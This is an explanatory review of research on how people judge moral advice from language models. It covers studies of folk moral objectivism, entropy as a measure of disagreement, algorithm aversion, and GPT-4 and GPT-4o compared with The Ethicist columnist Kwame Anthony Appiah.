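# How People Judge Language Models' Answers to Subjective and Objective Moral Questions

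## What makes a moral question objective or subjective, and how confidence is measured

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for moral advice. Research on how they judge the answers is new and draws on the psychology of advice, experimental philosophy and studies of trust in machines. In a typical experiment, participants read a moral question with an answer from a model, a person or both. They then report how good they find the answer, how much they trust its source, or what they would do after reading it. The results depend heavily on which question the experimenter picks.

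Suppose a model is asked whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, and whether it is permissible to help a terminally ill friend die if the friend is in terrible pain and wants to. It answers yes to both. Nearly everyone agrees with the first answer, so a reader who is 99% sure of it runs little risk of being wrong. It is less clear what confidence in the second answer means. It could mean being sure that helping is permissible, that most people would say so, that the model reasoned well, or only that a sensible adviser could give that answer. All four are true of the answer about the bank robbery, but some could be true of the answer about the dying friend without the others.

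### Correct answers and agreed answers

Whether a moral question is subjective is separate from whether it is controversial. Calling the bank robbery question objective and the assisted death question subjective, mainly because assisted death is more controversial, confuses the two distinctions.

A moral question is objective for the person judging it if they believe it has a correct answer regardless of what anyone thinks. It is subjective if they believe the answer depends on individual or cultural opinion. Separately, a question is clear if nearly everyone gives the same answer, and contested if informed people disagree about it. A survey can show that a question is clear and how many people believe it has a correct answer, but not whether it has one.

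Someone who thinks abortion is wrong, and knows that half their neighbours disagree, may well think those neighbours are mistaken. They are treating abortion as an objective question, though a contested one. Someone else may think giving to charity is good and expect everyone to agree, but still see this as an attitude people happen to share, which makes the question subjective and clear for them.

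People often confuse whether a moral claim is objective with whether it applies to everyone. *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) separates the two, because universality concerns whom a claim holds for and objectivity concerns what makes it true. The paper also distinguishes two ways of denying objectivity. On the first view, a moral claim reports an attitude, as "that hurts" reports a pain, so it can be true or false. On the second, it only expresses the attitude, like "ouch", and is neither true nor false. Few people outside philosophy have names for these views, which makes it hard to ask about them.

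### What people say when psychologists ask

Goodwin and Darley (2008) set the pattern for this research in *The psychology of meta-ethics*. They gave Princeton students 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, and had them rate their agreement from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, the 50 students also marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. That wording is flawed because a student could circle "true" just to show strong feeling. In the second experiment, 76 students, five of them from a theological seminary, instead answered yes or no when asked if there could be a correct answer as to whether each statement was true.

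| Statement | Mean agreement (1 to 6) | Said there can be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam to get the job is wrong | 5.63 | 83% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.29 | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.62 | 79% |
| Giving a friend a false alibi in a murder case is permissible | 2.14 | 66% |
| Anonymously giving much of one's income to charity is good | 5.43 | 51% |
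| Research on stem cells from IVF embryos is permissible | 4.84 | 24% |
| Abortion before the third month is permissible | 4.03 | 22% |
| Helping a terminally ill friend to die is permissible | 4.38 | 17% |

The same share of students (83%) said there was a correct answer about bank robbery as about human evolution. Fewer said so about assisted death than about whether Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown (25%). The students agreed more strongly about charity than about robbery, but they split almost evenly on whether the charity question has a correct answer. Only 9 of the 76 students gave the same reply for all eight moral statements, so few were applying a single theory of morality to all of them.

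Agreement and objectivity tend to rise together, but Goodwin and Darley argue that their student participants could tell them apart. The students felt strongly that Bill Clinton was a better speaker than George W. Bush (5.37), yet three quarters of them denied that this had a correct answer. Conversely, a person can have no idea whether Mars is bigger than Venus and still be certain that the question has a correct answer.

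In the second half of each experiment, the students learned that an earlier participant sharply disagreed with them about certain statements. They were asked whether this person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. In the second experiment, 70% of the replies about moral statements were fully objective, meaning the student held that a correct answer was possible and that the other person was surely mistaken. On a three-point scale of objectivity, moral statements averaged 2.60, compared with 2.70 for facts, 1.97 for conventions and 1.43 for tastes.

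This is the source of the claim that people treat ethics as almost as objective as science, but the experimenters chose statements on which each student had strong views. In the second experiment, these were about cheating and robbery for nearly every student, and the rest were about racial discrimination. No one in that experiment had to say whether a person who disagreed about abortion or assisted death was mistaken. The comparison with science holds for some of the clearest moral questions available, and the table suggests it would have looked very different for contested ones.

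People also differ in whether they see a moral question as objective. Students who grounded their morals in a divine being gave more objective answers in all three of the 2008 experiments, the last of which surveyed 247 students. Political outlook made no difference. Roughly one student in five thought abortion had a correct answer, and one in six thought bank robbery did not, so an experimenter cannot tell from the topic alone whether a person will treat a question as objective.

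### Why agreement makes a question look objective

In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), the same two psychologists found that beliefs about bad acts seem more objective than beliefs about good ones, which fits the gap between robbery and charity. Participants also saw a moral belief as more objective the more widely they thought others shared it. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, note that this held even after accounting for how strongly participants themselves agreed. When the experimenters raised how much consensus participants perceived, their answers became more objectivist, so the link was more than a correlation.

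The two distinctions are logically separate, but people use one as a guide to the other. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, think this is reasonable because if almost everyone arrives at the same moral view, that is some reason to believe the view is true for everyone. Their experiments indicate that people do make this inference.

Moss and colleagues instead offer a social explanation. They propose that saying an issue has one right answer signals that you will not tolerate dissent, which is less risky when most people agree with you. Their participants saw a relativist (someone who holds that each side can be correct by its own standards) as more tolerant, more empathic and better company than an objectivist. Participants also adjusted their stance when asked to answer in a way that would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But in the last study, participants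 who only learned that such a person would evaluate them did not change their answers. The studies therefore provide good evidence about how people see relativists, but weaker evidence about why people become relativists.

None of these experiments involved a chatbot. But if the effect of consensus carries over, a reply that opens with "people disagree about this" gives the reader a reason to doubt that there is a correct answer before it offers any view.

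### Did the participants understand the question?

The most serious objection to this research is that participants were answering a different question from the one intended. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) re-examined the explanations that students in the first 2008 experiment had written for why someone might disagree with them. Goodwin and Darley had excluded only 7 of 102 responses as misreadings. Bush and Moss coded 100 of the responses and judged that just 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44% interpreted it in some unintended way, and 15% were unclear. A common misreading was that the other person had special circumstances in mind, such as an emergency that might excuse robbing a bank. A student who assumes this will say, correctly, that neither person need be mistaken, even if the student is not a relativist.

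People can also say that both sides of a disagreement could be correct because they are unsure of the answer. Bush and Moss cite the philosopher James Beebe, who asked people about two parties who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. About 45% of his American participants said both could be correct. They probably meant that either party might be right, for all anyone knows, not that the truth about Caesar is relative. A third possible explanation of the link with consensus is therefore that people are less sure about contested issues and say "both could be correct" to express uncertainty rather than relativism.

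The recoding is limited because its percentages come from one coder and concern the question about disagreement, whereas the figures in the table come from a different question in a later experiment. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) points out a problem with that later question. Someone who thinks that culture decides what is right can agree that there is a correct answer about robbery, namely the one their culture gives. So the 83% may include people who are not objectivists in the philosopher's sense. The review also reports that the variation from issue to issue has replicated several times. That makes the pattern solid, but it is less certain what the pattern represents.

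The same two researchers then tried to build a better test in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019). They taught participants the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, checked that they had understood it, and offered answers for six positions. The survey took 45 minutes on average, and the researchers dropped 55 of the 172 participants for careless or poor responses. Among the remaining 117, 77% of answers about morality in general and 89% of answers about particular issues denied that there are moral truths independent of what people think. Even the ranking of issues changed, with only 2% of answers on racial discrimination favouring objective truth, compared with 14% on abortion.

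Those totals are also open to some doubt. One task offered six theories, two of which counted as objective. Choosing at random would give 67% non-objective answers, and the participants gave 68%. They chose some theories four times as often as others, so they were not choosing at random, but a total so close to chance is still weak evidence. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that the uneven options are a potential problem. Other redesigns have shifted the results toward objectivism. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, revisited the finding that people become relativist when the party who disagrees is an alien. They varied whether the alien could understand the harmful act, among other changes, and found high rates of objectivism.

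Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how many people are moral objectivists. For research on AI advice, it matters more that people think they can be mistaken about some moral questions but see others as matters of opinion, and that they disagree about which are which. This affects research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to a machine's even when the machine's is as good. To test whether this tendency is stronger on subjective questions, researchers have to ask participants which questions they consider subjective.

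### Putting a number on disagreement

How contested a question is can at least be measured. The usual tool is entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of people who give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the available answers. H is measured in bits. With two answers, H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly.

For a 95/5 split, the majority contributes 0.95 × 0.07 and the minority 0.05 × 4.32, for a total entropy of 0.29 bits. For a 55/45 split, the terms are 0.55 × 0.86 and 0.45 × 1.15, which total 0.99 bits. Entropy rises steeply at first as agreement falls from 100%, so an 80/20 split already scores 0.72 bits, closer to the maximum of 1 than to 0. Sorting questions into clear and contested requires a cut-off, including in question sets built to test models, such as MoralChoice and No-Consensus. Adding a third answer,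 "it depends", raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.58.

Entropy works just as well for measuring how divided people are over whether a moral question has a correct answer. In the 2008 table, the entropy of the students' replies is almost exactly 1 bit for charity and 0.66 bits for assisted death, so they were more divided over whether the goodness of charity is a matter of fact than over whether the permissibility of assisted death is.

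### Confidence and its stand-ins

Confidence is how sure a person says they are that an answer, or the model giving it, is right or sound. Few experiments on moral advice ask about it directly, and most measure something related.

| Measure | What the participant does | How it can run high when confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Rates the adviser's competence, honesty or reliability | The reader trusts the model in general and doubts this answer |
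| Usefulness | Rates how much the answer helps | The answer raises a point the reader had missed, then reaches a doubtful verdict |
| Agreement | Says whether they share the verdict | The reader leans the same way, but only just |
| Acceptability | Says whether the answer is fit to give or follow | The reader would tolerate the answer without giving it |
| Choice | Picks one answer over another | Both answers are weak, and one has to win |
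| Reliance | Changes a judgment or an action to match | The reader does not notice the influence |

Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a real example of the last row. In a 2023 study, people who read a model's moral advice were more likely to act as it advised than people who had not read it, but they believed it had not swayed them. If the researchers had only asked people whether the advice influenced them, they would have missed this effect.

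None of these measures shows that the advice was good, either. The same article reports that people are more likely to take advice from someone they see as an expert. But in experiments with a word-search game, players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers.

### Calibration, and where it runs out

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, which shows whether their confidence is justified. If a reader judges ten of a model's answers with an average confidence of 90%, and eight are correct, the reader is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

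Ten answers are too few to prove much. If each answer really had a 90% chance of being right, eight or fewer would still be right about one time in four. An average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a reader is 100% sure of five answers, three of which are right, and 60% sure of another five, all of which are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, even though the reader is 40 points overconfident on the first five answers and 40 points underconfident on the other five. Careful researchers therefore compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence as well as overall.

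All of this assumes that each question has a known correct answer. For the question about the dying friend, suppose that 55% of people say helping is permissible and 45% say it is not. A reader can be confident that most people would agree with the model, and a researcher can score that belief against a poll. A poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too large to show which side has the majority, but a poll of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points.

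The poll also settles whether the model was *right* if the reader thinks that the majority in a culture decides what is permissible there. In that case, 55% is enough. A reader who thinks there is a correct answer whatever people believe can treat the poll as evidence at most, since even a 95/5 majority could be wrong.

On either view, there is no answer key for scoring confidence that the model's reasoning is sound. A researcher can check the reasoning for contradictions and for false claims about medicine or law, which will rule out some bad answers, but plenty of answers on both sides will pass. The 55% and the 45% disagree about the remaining question of how much weight a friend's suffering and wishes should have against a rule forbidding anyone to help end a life.

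## Whether people trust AI less on subjective moral questions

The evidence covered here is only indirect that people trust AI least on subjective moral questions, such as whether it is permissible to help a dying friend end their life. People tend to trust algorithms less on matters of opinion than on matters of fact, and many dislike the idea of a machine making moral decisions. But none of the researchers below asked people both whether a moral question had a correct answer and how confident they were in a model's reply to it.

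### Measurable tasks and matters of intuition

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. The paper calls tasks objective if they involve measurable facts, and subjective if they are open to interpretation and rest on opinion or intuition. Participants saw analysing data and giving directions as very objective, and thought algorithms did both better than human experts. They thought the opposite about hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

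In one experiment, the researchers measured behavior by running ads for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. About 0.5% of people clicked on the ad for algorithmic dating advice, compared with between 1.6% and 2.1% for each of the other three ads. For financial advice, people were about equally likely to click on the human and algorithm ads.

Dating differs from finance in many ways besides objectivity, so it is more informative to change only how a single task is described. In another experiment, an algorithm predicted the future value of a stock index. The researchers told some participants that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and told others that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on the algorithm was about 0.4 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. But this gap almost closed among participants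 who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Their average reliance was 0.36 even with the subjective description.

Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* also describes an attempt to make dating seem more objective. The researchers compared a neutral Facebook ad for algorithmic dating advice with one that said studies had found objective data to be the best guide to choosing a partner. The second ad drew more clicks, perhaps because it changed how people saw dating, but an ad that cites studies in favour of a product might draw more clicks anyway. The stock index experiment is better evidence that how people see a task affects their trust.

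Researchers still apply this finding to moral advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisers, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. However, the experiments behind the finding count a task as objective if people can measure it. Nobody can measure whether it is wrong to rob a bank for a holiday, though most of the Princeton students thought that question had a correct answer. Someone who believes robbery is wrong whatever anyone thinks is treating the question as objective, but they might still doubt a machine's answer if they believe it takes a conscience to see why robbery is wrong.

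### Machines that make moral decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), published before chatbots were widely available, reported nine studies of online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, participants read about a decision that either a person or a machine would make, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or machine to make it.

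| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants preferred human decision-makers even when the machine's decision turned out well. They rated a computer that chose a successful operation slightly lower than a doctor who chose one that killed the child. In a further experiment on missile strikes, Bigman and Gray varied whether the strike succeeded, and the gap between ratings of the human and the machine did not change significantly.

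Participants thought the machines were less able to think than people and far less able to feel. These perceptions statistically accounted for much of the aversion. But giving the surgical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions did not raise its permissibility rating by a statistically significant amount (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat voice and no emotions).

Evidence of skill sometimes made people more willing to let a computer decide. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to make the decision. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. This weakly suggests that people are more open to machines on moral decisions that someone can score, because a success rate gives them a standard for judging the decision-maker. But when each participant read about only one decision-maker, raising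 its success rate from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on the ratings.

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually keep the final decision for themselves. Bigman and Gray tested a similar arrangement by asking 100 people whether a computer, a doctor, or a doctor with a computer's recommendation should decide about the surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the recommendation. Most therefore wanted the computer's advice, though they did not necessarily trust it as much as a person's. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, reports four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the AI's advice was utilitarian.

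Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether the aversion is specific to morality. Their studies also cannot show whether it is stronger on subjective moral questions. Deciding on surgery depends partly on the medical odds, and deciding on parole depends partly on predicting whether someone will reoffend. The gap between human and machine was 1.6 points for parole and less than 1 point for surgery, but the two decisions differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to objectivity.

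### Enforcing a moral rule

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* They distinguish moral compliance, which means upholding rules that someone else has set, from moral decision-making, which includes working out what the rules should be. They expected people to prefer AI to humans for compliance because a machine has nothing to gain from bending the rules.

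Their first four studies were only about compliance. Participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically but could make more money by cutting corners. Either an AI called Evalu8 or a human checked its conduct, and both had completed the same ethical training. Participants then said how likely they were to buy from the company. In the banking study, the score also included how appropriate they found the checker's actions. All scores are out of 7.

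| Study | Participants | Company | AI checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 online | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 396 students in Australia | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | (same students) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 299 online | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 online | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | (same participants) | Athletic shoes, checker with a bad record | 3.49 | 3.19 |

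Each student in Study 2 read about one product, and each participant in Study 4 read about a checker either with or without a bad record.

In Study 3, participants also rated how much they suspected the checker of ulterior motives. Suspicion averaged 4.36 for the human and 3.02 for the AI, and this difference statistically explained part of the AI's advantage. But the researchers only measured these suspicions and did not experimentally vary them, so participants who already liked the idea of the AI may have rated it favorably on both scales.

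Study 4 tested whether the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of ulterior motives. The researchers told half the participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the explanation were right, the AI's advantage should have disappeared in this group. The AI led by 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 points without it, and the planned test showed no sign of the predicted change (p = .957).

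Nyilasy and colleagues respond that people believe so firmly in human self-interest that the new information could not overcome this belief. The information made participants more suspicious of both checkers, but they still suspected the human more than the AI (5.34 versus 4.84). Because participants did not suspect the two equally, as Study 4 required, the explanation remains possible but unconfirmed.

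The choice of human is a bigger problem. The human checker in these scenarios was a company executive, and in most of them the researchers mentioned that executives earned more when the company did. The AI was therefore being compared with someone who had an obvious conflict of interest. An outside inspector on a fixed salary would have been a tougher comparison.

### Making the rule instead

Study 5 directly compared applying ethical standards with defining them. The researchers asked 302 people in the United States to imagine a clothing company that wanted to pay everyone fairly and keep forced labour out of its supply chain. For 153 of them, the company had already committed to outside standards on the treatment of workers and needed someone to apply them consistently. For the other 149, the company had no such standards and needed someone to define them. Participants then used a slider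 to show whether they thought an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI).

People were more open to AI when the moral standard was already in place. The average was 46.89 for applying the standards and 34.47 for defining them, a difference of 12 points (p = .003). Both averages were below the midpoint of 50, so participants did not prefer the AI for either task. They clearly preferred the human for defining standards, but with 153 people and such varied answers, the average for applying them was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

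The AI came out ahead in all the earlier studies, but its lead disappeared in Study 5. For that study, the researchers dropped the word "executive", gave the human a name and changed what they measured. It is therefore impossible to be sure why the lead disappeared, but the conflict of interest is an obvious possible explanation.

People also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation of answers about applying standards was 38 points, compared with about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly across the slider, which means that many people put the slider near one end or the other. People's general attitude to AI accounted for about 17% of the variation in answers, while the difference between applying standards and defining them accounted for about 3%.

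Participants also explained their answers in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations by theme.

| Main reason given | Applying standards | Defining standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no ulterior motives | 35% | 18% |
| Moral situations need a human | 33% | 52% |
| Something else | 32% | 30% |

The explanations in the second row described moral situations as emotional, subjective or complex, so the 52% doesn't measure how many people thought the question was subjective. It would also include someone who believes that there is a correct answer about fair pay but that finding it takes compassion. A third of the people who read about applying ready-made standards still thought the job needed a human.

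### Whether a rule makes a question objective

Having a rule to apply is different from believing that a moral question has a correct answer, so Study 5 doesn't show that people trust AI more on objective moral questions than on subjective ones. Suppose a hospital allows assisted death only when two doctors have signed a form. Whether both have signed is a factual question with a correct answer, and an AI can check it. But people will disagree as much as they did before the rule about whether the hospital should help patients die.

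Conversely, an AI could judge the bank robbery without a written rule and still be answering a question that most of those students considered objective.

In Study 5, the clothing company case concerned forced labour for every participant, but the study varied whether somebody had already written the standards down. Nearly everybody condemns forced labour, and most people would probably say that this is more than a matter of opinion. Participants never said whether they thought the question had a correct answer, so the 12-point difference cannot show how much that belief matters.

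Defining standards also gives the AI more power than checking suppliers does, because a mistake in the standards affects every worker the company deals with, while a checking mistake might let through one bad supplier. Someone could prefer a human to define the standards because the stakes are higher. Castelo and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms for tasks with serious consequences.

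Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can also take judgment when rules are ambiguous or conflict with one another. For example, someone has to decide whether a twelve-hour shift in a hot factory meets a code that requires safe working conditions. If participants imagined cases like this, the two jobs would have seemed more alike, and the experiment would understate the difference between pure rule-following and moral judgment.

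Study 5 supports the narrower claim that people are more willing to involve AI in ethics when someone else has already settled the standard. By that logic, an employee might be more willing to ask a chatbot whether a company's gift policy allows a bottle of wine from a client than whether accepting it would be wrong.

### Trust by topic in the United Kingdom

The studies above used imaginary companies and machines. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) measured trust in the chatbots people actually use, by surveying 2,002 adults in December 2025. For two of six topics, each person rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from several sources, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

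Only 38% of people trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 63% on elections, 67% on health, 69% on legal matters, 70% on climate change and 71% on public services. About 10% trusted them "very much" on relationships, compared with 18% on health.

This fits the idea that people trust AI less where answers depend more on opinion, but the survey had no topic labelled as moral. Relationship advice includes moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating, and many practical ones, such as how to start an awkward conversation. Health and law also raise moral questions, but people asked about the accuracy of health information are more likely to think of symptoms than of assisted death.

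The wording may also have lowered the figure for relationships. A person who thinks there is no correct answer about whether to forgive a partner may find it odd to trust anyone's "accuracy", and could answer "not at all" without thinking that a chatbot gives worse advice than a friend. On relationships, people trusted friends, experts and online search more than chatbots, but they trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots. Some of the doubt is therefore about getting relationship advice from any impersonal source.

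Although trust is low, some people still talk to chatbots about personal matters. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. Another question asked about deep and meaningful conversations, with religion and morality among the examples, and 25% said they had these at least occasionally.

The public probably trusts chatbots less than Enock and Margetts's sample does. They recruited volunteers from an online research platform, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of people in the UK in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users' odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times those of other people, depending on the topic. The high share of users in the sample affects the overall level of trust more than it affects the large gap between relationships and the other topics.

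### Objective and subjective answers in economics

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, used a design much closer to the one needed, but with questions about economics. Participants judged whether five answers to either objective or subjective questions were correct, and learned whether the answers came from human economists or AI chatbots.

The paper includes a model of why aversion to AI might depend on the type of question. A reader judges an answer partly by what they can see in it and partly by what they already believe about its source. In the model, their estimate of its quality is a weighted average:

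estimated quality = (τ_s × s + τ_p × μ) / (τ_s + τ_p)

Here s is how good the answer looks, and μ is how good the reader expects answers from that source to be. The weights τ_s and τ_p represent how precise each piece of information is. The reader approves of the answer if the estimate is at least c, which represents any dislike of the source itself.

Suppose a reader expects economists to be 10 points better than chatbots, and then sees equally good answers from each. The reader's estimates of the two will differ by 2 points if the evidence in the answers is four times as precise as the prior belief, and by 8 points if the prior belief is four times as precise as the evidence. Doubts about an AI's ability should therefore matter most when readers find it hard to judge the answer for themselves. A dislike of machines, by contrast, would raise the threshold c by the same amount for every question.

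"Subjective" has yet another meaning in the model, where a judgment is more subjective when the reader has less precise information about quality. Someone unsure of the answer to a moral question would therefore rely on their opinion of the source, even if they considered the question objective.

In the experiment, Antoniou found no evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants did not systematically favour answers credited to economists over answers credited to chatbots. They may have thought economists and chatbots were equally capable and had no preference between them. They also judged actual answers, whereas most participants in the studies above judged what a machine might do.

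It is unclear how well this applies to ethics, where people may care more about whether an adviser can feel or has a conscience. The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence, because participants could only mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

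## Ethical advice judged before and after it is read

People who judge an imaginary machine may dislike what they picture rather than the advice a chatbot would give them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared people's preferences before and after they read real advice. The researchers took their dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral questions.

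### GPT-4 against a newspaper ethicist

The researchers began with a pilot in 2023, which *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) describes in more detail. They collected 20 dilemmas that the column had published between May and August of that year and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer each one once. This version dated from March 2023, so its training data could not have included those columns, though it probably included some of Appiah's earlier ones. The researchers gave the model one of his replies as an example of style and told it to write in the first person. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343, which matters because people may find a longer answer more convincing.

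Terwiesch and Meincke wrote that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so they asked people how useful the advice in their study would be to the person facing the dilemma. One letter came from a man whose trust fund paid him $25,000 a month, but who had told his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, that he was a consultant. GPT-4 replied that the secret had denied the spouse an informed choice about how hard to work, and encouraged him to tell the truth.

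They put this question to 100 people from the online research platform Prolific, 69 MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. None of the participants knew who had written each reply. Some rated single replies from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful), and others saw both replies and chose the more useful one.

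| Group | Appiah's mean rating | GPT-4's mean rating | Choices that favoured GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The ratings were almost tied, but 57% of all choices favoured GPT-4. Both can be true because someone who would rate both replies 5 still has to pick one, so a slight preference can appear in the choices while barely affecting the ratings. The preference was only just statistically significant, and it came mostly from the online participants.

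Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes Meincke calling the experts "probably the gold standard". The pilot gives no sign that experts think less of GPT-4's advice than of Appiah's, but it is too small to show that they think equally well of it. Only six experts rated single replies, and 11 made all 110 choices between GPT-4 and Appiah. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of choosing GPT-4 runs from 0.51 to 3.00, so experts in general could prefer Appiah about two to one or GPT-4 three to one.

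Readers can find advice useful even when it is wrong. Terwiesch told the magazine that Appiah attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". Terwiesch and Meincke similarly suggest that training on human feedback may make a model agreeable and steer it away from controversial statements. They add that averaging the ratings penalises advice that some readers love and others hate. If Appiah is right, GPT-4 scored well partly by staying close to what most people already thought, which would please readers whether or not the advice was correct.

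### A larger comparison with GPT-4o

Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and her colleagues reported a stronger result for AI in research first posted online in 2024. In their first study, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments written by GPT-3.5-turbo or by other people. According to The Decoder, the participants found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgments more often, but the differences were small.

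The second study used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a stronger human adviser, Appiah. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that they considered GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality for which The Decoder reported no significant difference.

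Asking readers whether advice is correct comes closer to measuring their confidence than asking whether it is useful. But a correctness rating doesn't show how sure they are, or whether they think the dilemma has a correct answer.

Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data covered at least part of the period when the dilemmas appeared, so the model might have seen some of the letters, or even Appiah's answers to them. Their own pilot avoided this problem.

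The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected more broadly in Scientific American that people reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had reached after long thought, and that it was "wrongheaded" to treat the average of their casual judgments as more reliable than his. The finding that readers preferred GPT-4o's advice still stands, but calling the model a better ethicist would require some standard other than readers' approval. Terwiesch himself told the magazine that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from how the model delivers it.

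OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so these results describe the advice people could get from its chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

### Choosing an adviser and choosing advice

Meincke and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2025, with 642 people from Prolific. Each person read five of the 20 dilemmas and imagined being the reader who had written in. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups.

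| Group | People | What they saw | What they chose | Choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 219 | The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Named sources | 211 | The dilemma and both replies, labelled | The more useful reply | 46.8% |
| Hidden sources | 212 | The dilemma and both replies, unlabelled | The more useful reply | 53.7% |

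The best measure of algorithm aversion here is the 6.9-point gap between how often people chose the human's reply when the sources were named (53.2%) and when they were hidden (46.3%). The researchers instead treat every choice of the human as algorithm aversion, and describe it as falling from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%. But people cannot be averse to a source they don't know about, so the 46.3% only shows how often they thought the human expert's reply was more useful.

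Readers' choices depended more on the dilemma than on whether they knew the sources. In the fitted model, a typical reader who knew the sources would choose the AI's reply about 46% of the time on an average dilemma, 61% on a dilemma one standard deviation more favourable to AI, and 32% on one a standard deviation less favourable. Hiding the sources would raise the 46% only to 54%. Because results varied so much among just 20 dilemmas, the 53.7% is weak evidence that readers would also prefer GPT-4's advice on a new set.

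Participants in the two reading groups also rated each reply out of 7. The averages from the fitted model were 5.18 for the expert and 4.90 for the AI when the sources were named, and 4.94 and 5.05 when they were hidden. Naming the sources raised the expert's average by 0.24 points and lowered the AI's by 0.15, though the AI's drop was not statistically significant. Part of the apparent penalty for AI advice may therefore come from people rating advice higher when they know an expert wrote it.

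### Why there are two odds ratios

Meincke and colleagues report the difference between choosing before reading and choosing with named sources as an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds of choosing AI before reading = 0.274 / 0.726 = 0.377

odds of choosing AI with named sources = 0.468 / 0.532 = 0.880

odds ratio = 0.880 / 0.377 = 2.33

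People were about 1.7 times as likely to choose the AI (46.8% against 27.4%), not 2.33 times, because 2.33 is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. The paper gives a higher odds ratio of 2.62 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 3.35), from a model that allows the preference for the human or the AI to vary by participant and by dilemma.

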